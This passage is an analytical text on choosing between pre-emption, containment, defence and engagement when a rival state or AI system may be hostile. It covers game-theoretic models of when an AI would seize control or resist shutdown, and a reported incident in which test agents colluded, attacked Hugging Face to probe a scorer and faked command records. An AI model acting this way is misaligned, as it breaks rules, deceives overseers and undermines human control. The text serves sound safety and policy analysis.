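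Verification therefore has to be fast as well as accurate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that verification may slow a race while both countries are far from AGI but start a sprint near the end, when the country behind can see that it is about to lose.

### The case against waiting

The opportunity to act may disappear before the information arrives. Suppose the chooser waits for the agency with 80% accuracy, and the only drawback is that an aggressive rival may gain a decisive advantage first and leave her with 5. At *h* = 0.4, waiting is still better than engaging at once unless the chance of this is above about 62%. The threshold is this high because engaging an aggressive rival would also leave her with 5.

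At *h* = 0.8 she would otherwise attack, with an expected utility of 44. Waiting for the report raises that to 48.8, but the gain disappears if the chance that an aggressive rival wins in the meantime is above about 15%. The argument for acting before the window closes is therefore much stronger for someone who already thinks the rival is probably aggressive. Overestimating *h* makes waiting look worse and attacking look better.

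A rival may also become harder to stop. If it disperses its data centres during a year's delay, and an attack's chance of success falls from 60% to 50% as a result, waiting at *h* = 0.8 is worth 43.9, just below the 44 from attacking now. The commitment problem also remains, because even a correct report on the rival's present aims can't show what it will want once it is stronger.

Finally, if the rival notices the delay, it may take it as weakness and speed up, or as restraint and slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival is substantially less likely to race if the other side refrains. They warn that a country that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause one. In 2025 they cited research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor published evidence on investment supported the view that China was then racing to AGI.

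Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme on either side. A government hiding a crash programme would also appear to be waiting, so a chooser who wants the rival to see her delay as restraint has to let the rival check that she isn't running one.

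## When the rival is an AI system

Developers instil an AI system's goals indirectly, through training, and can't yet check which goals it has learned. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would have little reason to bargain.

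The four options carry over.

| Option | Against an AI system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-empt | Delete it, retrain it or never build it | People lose its benefits, and it may resist |
| Contain | Limit its computing power, internet access or scope to improve itself | It becomes less useful, and may outgrow the limits |
| Defend | Protect society against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other weapons it might use | It can keep getting stronger |
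| Engage | Offer terms it would rather keep than break | It may keep them only until it can win |

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that retraining, like deletion, stops the AI from achieving its present goals, so retraining belongs in the first row. People can also decide not to create an AI rival, an option no state has with a foreign rival. Precautionary arguments favour not creating one, though this protects nobody if another developer does.

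Shutting an AI down may also be much safer than attacking a state. In the running table, an attack has a 60% chance of working. If a shutdown were certain to work and nothing else changed, pre-emption would be worth 30 against a restrained AI and 80 against an aggressive one, and it would become the best option once *h* passed 0.44 instead of 0.78. But shutdown becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at resisting, so people have a reason to act early, possibly against an AI that would have kept a deal.

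### Why people and an AI might fail to agree

Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, which also underlies Fearon's condition for peace between states. If a war over resources worth 1 would destroy a fifth of them and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both would do better with an even split, which gives each 0.5. But the two sides, like states, may disagree about who would win or not trust each other to keep the deal.

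Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the total, and the AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 while people put it at 0.2. The AI would want at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total and people would want at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. These shares add up to 1.12, so no deal is possible. With the same losses from war, this happens whenever the AI's estimate of its chance is more than 25 percentage points above people's.

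Goldstein thinks people and an AI are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Scores on tests of AI capabilities are a poor guide to the outcome. No such war has happened, and familiar weapons may not work as expected, since biological weapons don't affect software. He accepts that two sides can be equally unsure without disagreeing. But an AI may analyse the evidence quite differently from people, and people who see AI as a mere tool may assume they can't lose. Either side may also bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when nobody knows much about the AI's abilities.

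States already struggle to make credible promises when power is shifting between them, and the shift towards an AI could be larger and faster. Suppose people and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round decides who gets the resources in both rounds and destroys a fifth of them. People would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first round, but only 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first round is therefore worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, the AI can give them at most 1 in the first round, and in the second it needs to leave them only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Waiting is worth at most 1.24, so people would do better to attack even if the AI gave up everything in the first round.

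Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a shift like this. AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve AI. Goldstein worries most about sudden shifts because, according to an argument he cites from Fearon, rational sides may be able to manage gradual ones by bargaining.

Some of the most obvious bargains between people and an AI would change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch immediately becomes weaker. If people let it improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger, which leaves them with less leverage in the next negotiation.

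A war might also be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the other side will do the same is above 0.5. States build that confidence on shared conventions such as sparing civilians, which each side respects partly because it has civilians of its own to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be in human cities.

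Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and AI systems that analyse information more as people do. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could be over a border rather than over everything. The limits would probably have to come early, because people want them in order to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and a strong AI would resist them for that same reason.

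### When an AI would gain by seizing control

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would do better to seize control than to cooperate. The AI earns a reward *r* in each period until people shut it down, which they do with probability *s* per period. It values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 means a patient AI. It can also seize control at a one-off cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. The two policies are worth

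cooperate: *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *s*))

seize control: γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*

The AI's incentive to confront people is the value of seizing control minus the value of cooperating. With *r* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *s* = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI seizes control if *C* is less than about 49 periods of reward. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown per period, does so only if *C* is below about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, it wouldn't do so even if *C* were zero.

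Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and pre-empting it. He concludes that if the AI's incentive to fight is zero or positive, no stable peace exists and pre-emption is people's dominant strategy. But in his payoff table, people do better by trusting an AI that cooperates, so pre-emption doesn't dominate trust. People pre-empt because they expect the AI to fight. If the incentive is exactly zero, the AI gains nothing by fighting, so mutual trust is an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

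The result also depends on three strong assumptions. One is that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, that failure leaves the AI with nothing, and that an attempt reduces its payoff by 10 either way. The patient AI in the first example would then need a chance of success above 61%.

The model also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, although people control that risk. If they cut it from 1% to 0.1% per period, the patient AI would seize control only if the cost of doing so were below 8, instead of 49. If the AI were certain that nobody would ever shut it down, it would have no reason to seize control. The risk of shutdown is its only motive in this model, so people can make themselves safer by giving up the off-switch. That would be a bad choice if the AI had other reasons to want power, which the model leaves out.

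Finally, both sides know the AI's incentive. Yet Saklakov argues in the same paper that working out a complex AI's incentive may be computationally intractable. People who can't work it out must estimate *h* as before, and he acknowledges that they may then attack an AI that did not want to fight.

His claim that misaligned AI systems will almost always have a positive incentive relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that, in a broad class of models, an agent with a randomly chosen reward function will almost always avoid shutdown. Developers don't choose rewards at random, so the theorem is weaker evidence about any particular AI than "almost always" suggests.

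### Terms an AI would rather keep

Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of winning a conflict with people. Victory is worth 100 to it, defeat is worth nothing, and it loses 10 by fighting whether it wins or not. Its expected payoff from conflict is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so it fights if peace is worth 5 to it but not if peace is worth 25. If people face the same payoffs, their expected payoff from conflict is 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, so they would be better off giving the AI 25 and keeping 75.

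Salib and Goldstein argue that the law now lets an AI's owner delete or retrain it at will, and that the police and courts would take the owner's side. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

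One option is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. People could still make the AI work mostly for them, which in the model gives them 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI obeys because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But this peace depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. The two sides would have only 3,999 to divide, but the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The right also lacks credibility because people lose whatever it gives the AI, so they would be tempted to withdraw it.

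Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as companies do. A contract not to fight would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small trades. For example, people might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each side gets something it values more than what it gives up, so the gains build up over time, and a war would end them.

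In the illustrative case, suppose trade is worth 2.5 to the AI per period and always has a 90% chance of continuing into the next period. Peace is then worth 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25, so the AI doesn't fight.

If the AI thinks the chance of continuing is only 80%, peace is worth 12.5 to it, so it fights. The AI has some reason for doubt, because a legislature that grants rights can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would also lose the gains from trade by repealing them. That is less reassuring if people can build a more obedient AI to do the same work, and Salib and Goldstein expect companies to replace misaligned systems with better-aligned ones.

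The AI may also grow stronger. If peace remains worth 25 to it, it fights once its chance of winning passes 0.35. People could keep offering it better terms, but if they foresee having to do so, they may prefer to attack while they are ahead. Trade could speed up the shift in power, because the AI in Salib and Goldstein's example is paid in computing power, which helps make AI more capable. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI systems, but they expect that stage to last a long time. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by leaving some work to them and concentrating on what it does best.

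Satisfying some goals may require giving up an unacceptable share of resources. The next table shows the share *x* of all resources that would be worth 20 to the AI, the same as fighting, if winning means getting everything.

| Value of a share *x* to the AI | Share it needs |
|---|---|
| 100√*x* (a little goes a long way) | 4% |
| 100*x* (twice as much is twice as good) | 20% |
| 100*x*² (most of the value is in having nearly everything) | 45% |

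If people value resources in proportion to their share, they would give up at most 40% of them to avoid a conflict. They could make a deal with the first two kinds of AI but not with the third. An AI that valued only total control would refuse any partial share. Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't require people to know whether an AI is conscious, but its success depends heavily on the AI's aims.

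### What the attack on Hugging Face revealed about motives

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three researchers, two from the AI evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step reasoning.

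OpenAI had told each agent to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate the hidden data, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

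In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Saklakov's model does not cover this behaviour, because it assumes an AI that cares only about its own reward. Other agents were more self-interested. One judged that a script for sending the group information about the scorer might spoil its own result, so it deleted the script. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes a passage about an agent that refused to take part because it considered another agent's uploads malicious.

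The incident is also evidence about whether AI systems could act together against people. Goldstein argues that they could wage war without a government. Within five days these agents were assigning one another work, vetoing plans and signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Goldstein suggests that AI systems with very different designs might find it harder to coordinate. The incident doesn't test that, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model.

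An intelligence service would rarely get such a full record of a foreign government's deliberations. The agents put a lot of effort into faking the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning, which is some reason to trust it. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands, though the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them.

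The investigation's agreed scope also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the researchers couldn't test how it would respond to different incentives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into such questions could take weeks or months.

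The attack is therefore strong evidence that these agents would break explicit rules to get a passing score, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with a decisive advantage. An AI whose only aim was to pass and one whose aim was lasting power might both have studied the scorer. People could perhaps satisfy the first while giving up almost nothing, by awarding it credit for reporting that a task is impossible. The second might accept the same credit and still wait for a chance to gain power.

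## How such choices have been made in exercises and in history

Researchers have given officials and analysts fictional AI crises to see what they would recommend. Historians can also study the American government's debate in 1963 and 1964 over whether to attack China's nuclear programme. In both cases, the participants could not be sure what the rival wanted.

### RAND's Day After exercises

In a two-hour Day After AGI exercise, 10 to 16 players discuss what to do about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They then discuss it again after the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. RAND had earlier used the Day After format to study nuclear proliferation, according to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*.

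Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is a scenario about China's US$200 billion AGI programme. In the second turn, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Predd and colleagues report that players who expected an advantage for whoever reached AGI first favoured a more aggressive response. The government would have had to bypass its usual procedures to carry out that response.

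The belief in a first-mover advantage is about what AGI can do, not what China wants. Both columns of the running table already assume that the rival could gain a decisive advantage, so an analyst who asked these players only for *h* would have missed a main source of their disagreement. But the players already held their beliefs when they arrived, so the exercises can't show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. Someone who already wants to confront China may find it easier to believe that coming second would be ruinous.

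In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody can trace it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players took the roles of senior officials on the National Security Council. The players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. The players wanted China in an international coalition if terrorists were responsible, and wanted its immediate help to lock down networks if an AI system had acted on its own. They recognised that the government could not do all of this at once.

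They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are all forms of defence, and they still carry regret in Savage's sense, because defence in the running table scores 20 points below the best option against either type. Uncertainty could also make the players more aggressive. They said they would lean towards preventive action if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

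Fifty people took part in the four runs: 7 current or former principals (the most senior officials), 10 other current or former government staff, and 33 analysts. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had only one among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so the groups did not face exactly the same problem.

Players of a third scenario also gave priority to defence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players wanted better biological surveillance and early warning more than any other capability.

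RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations, but they have two limits that more runs would not remove. The scenario's designers decide what the AI can do, so players' reactions are not evidence that real AI will have those abilities. In the Robot Insurgency runs, all the players advised the same President, so no one could respond for China to an American move.

### Intelligence Rising

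Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players represent rivals racing to build radically transformative AI. It typically has four teams, which represent AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

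The companies generally raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority themselves. The teams typically split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to trust because deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors.

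Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable. This fits the running table's assumption that containment gains time but can provoke the rival. The facilitators also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. In the earlier race example, they would now give a safe second place a higher *u*, provided such an agreement held.

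In these games the side that was behind attacked, whereas Burdette and Demelash saw the greater danger in a state preserving a monopoly. The games are weak evidence against their view, because players who start a war lose nothing and have only a few hours to try their ideas. Players may also expect a catastrophe, since one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

The lessons come from structured interviews with the game's three lead facilitators, so "often" reflects what they remembered. They may have remembered games with wars better than games without them.

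### The American debate over China's bomb

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what the government did next.

Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on. But his administration began exploring the use of force without a thorough analysis of what difference a Chinese bomb would make. In July 1963 intelligence analysts wrote that a first bomb was unlikely to make China adopt a general policy of military aggression or take much greater military risks. They also expected China to feel stronger and become more assertive near its borders. The acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau said the two conclusions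 seemed contradictory.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had listed ways to coerce China that April, from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, air attacks on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic. Even if force made China sign a nuclear test ban, China might not comply, and an American attack carried a strong risk of retaliation and escalation. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China escalated or gave in.

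In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. He predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, because he thought those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

Two months later Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed looking into a nuclear attack.

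Meanwhile, Johnson, a State Department planner, had been writing the missing analysis. His *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963) concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance in Asia. As Burr and Richelson describe his argument, China wanted the bomb to deter attacks on its territory and was "exceedingly unlikely" to use it first unless the mainland was under serious attack. He worried more that neighbouring countries would accommodate China and loosen their ties with Washington. He expected China to keep causing familiar military problems, such as border wars and support for revolutionaries, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

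Robert Johnson's case depended heavily on American strength. Because the United States could devastate China without suffering the same in return, even hostile Chinese leaders would have reason to be careful. In the running example, this argument would raise the payoffs in the aggressive column without lowering *h*. If defence were worth at least 50 against an aggressive rival, it would dominate pre-emption.

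Johnson (1964) examined an attack on China's nuclear plants in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*. He thought it would, at best, put them out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in less favourable circumstances. Aerial photographs might have missed some plants, and a more permanent effect would require destroying research facilities and probably killing the scientists and engineers. He saw an argument for attacking early, because once China had a stockpile, no attacker could count on destroying every weapon. But he concluded that the bomb was not important enough to justify great political harm or high military risks.

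Bundy was still drawn to force. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* that he wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a possible strike. But Lyndon Johnson, who had become President after Kennedy's assassination, faced an election and wanted to avoid a direct confrontation. The Soviet Union still would not help. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

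That December, George Rathjens of the arms control agency reopened the question in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, but by then top officials no longer thought an attack was viable unless China first committed a major act of aggression.

The test showed how poorly American analysts had understood the programme. They had assumed the first bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. They had also mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. In 1963 they had judged the uranium plant at Lanzhou too small to make weapons-grade material, when it was months from producing enough for a bomb. Both plants were on Robert Johnson's list of known targets, so an attack might still have hit the right one, but perhaps too late to prevent the test. In August 1964 an intelligence estimate still put the first test after the end of the year, according to Burr in *The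 United States, China, and the Bomb*.

Johnson's view of Chinese aims has held up better. China fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it has never used a nuclear weapon. In 2000 the Taiwanese news agency CNA reported on a study in which Burr described China's small deterrent, kept on low alert, and its policy of no first use. He warned that tensions over Taiwan and American missile defences could change both. China's arsenal has grown considerably since then.

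One good outcome doesn't prove that holding back was the right choice. The case also doesn't transfer easily to AI. Johnson could count on overwhelming American superiority whatever China wanted, but if AGI gave a rival a decisive advantage, his main reason for calm would no longer apply.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Other governments did attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if they had already fought the other country, if the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged, or if the country with the programme was highly autocratic. Leaders therefore seem to have responded to something like *h*, the hostility they expected. The pattern helps explain when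 states attack, but it doesn't show whether attacking works.

The evidence on delaying a rival is mixed. Allied sabotage and bombing in 1943 disrupted heavy water production in Norway for Germany's nuclear programme, but Germany was far from building a bomb. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret enrichment programme. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

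The delay caused by an attack is hard to measure because nobody knows when the programme would otherwise have succeeded. Attackers also tend to choose targets they think they can destroy, so their record may overstate how well an attack would work on a harder target.

The length of the delay strongly affects the comparison in the running table. Pre-emption's payoff of 50 against an aggressive rival assumes that a successful attack is worth 80. If success delayed the rival by only a few years and was worth less than about 63, the payoff would fall below 40 and containment would dominate the attack. An AI programme might recover even faster than a nuclear one, because its owners can keep copies of a trained model in several places, while a bombed enrichment plant has to be rebuilt. But replacing thousands of scarce chips could take years, and we can't tell from the nuclear record which of these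 would matter more.

### Checking a finished analysis

The exercises and the debate over China suggest five errors to look for in an analysis that already has a recommendation.

| Error | Sign of it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One favoured scenario | The recommendation assumes a single account of the rival, and contrary reports get no answer | Rank the options again under the best competing account |
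| Worst cases on one side only | One option can end in catastrophe, while the others have only average results | Write down the worst realistic outcome of every option |
| No break-even stated | The text calls the rival "probably hostile" but doesn't say how probable that has to be | Calculate the *h* at which the recommendation changes |
| Rival's reaction left out | The rival behaves the same way whatever the chooser does | Ask what the rival would do after seeing each option |
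| Rule chosen after its result was known | The only argument for the rule is that its answer seems sensible | Record the rule and the reason for it before filling in the payoffs |

The plutonium assumption was an error of the first kind. Taiwan's intelligence services believed that the Lanzhou plant was already active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have believed the report.

Early discussion of the Chinese bomb focused on the danger of letting China have it and left out the worst cases of attacking. The Joint Chiefs corrected this by adding the risk that an attack would escalate. Someone arguing for restraint can make the opposite mistake by describing in detail the war an attack could start, but not what an aggressive rival might do with a decisive advantage.

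Robert Johnson did allow for the rival's reaction, warning that if the United States threatened China's nuclear plants in advance, China would build air defences around them and make an attack much harder. Formal race models also include reactions, but only those the modeller has thought of.

The last error is hard to detect because several rules are respectable. In the running table, maximin supports containment, minimax regret supports defence, and expected utility at *h* = 0.4 supports engagement, so an official who already prefers one of these options can find a rule to justify it. Reporting the results under all three rules makes it harder to hide that the rule was chosen to fit the preference.

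Suppose a memo puts *h* at 0.8 and recommends an attack because attacking has an expected utility of 44 and containment 43. Containment does better if *h* is below 0.78, if the attack's chance of success is below about 58% rather than the assumed 60%, or if success against an aggressive rival is worth less than about 78 rather than 80. Johnson's doubts about missed targets and short delays would be enough to reverse the recommendation. The memo should also explain why expected utility is the right rule here, since both maximin and minimax regret would reject the attack.
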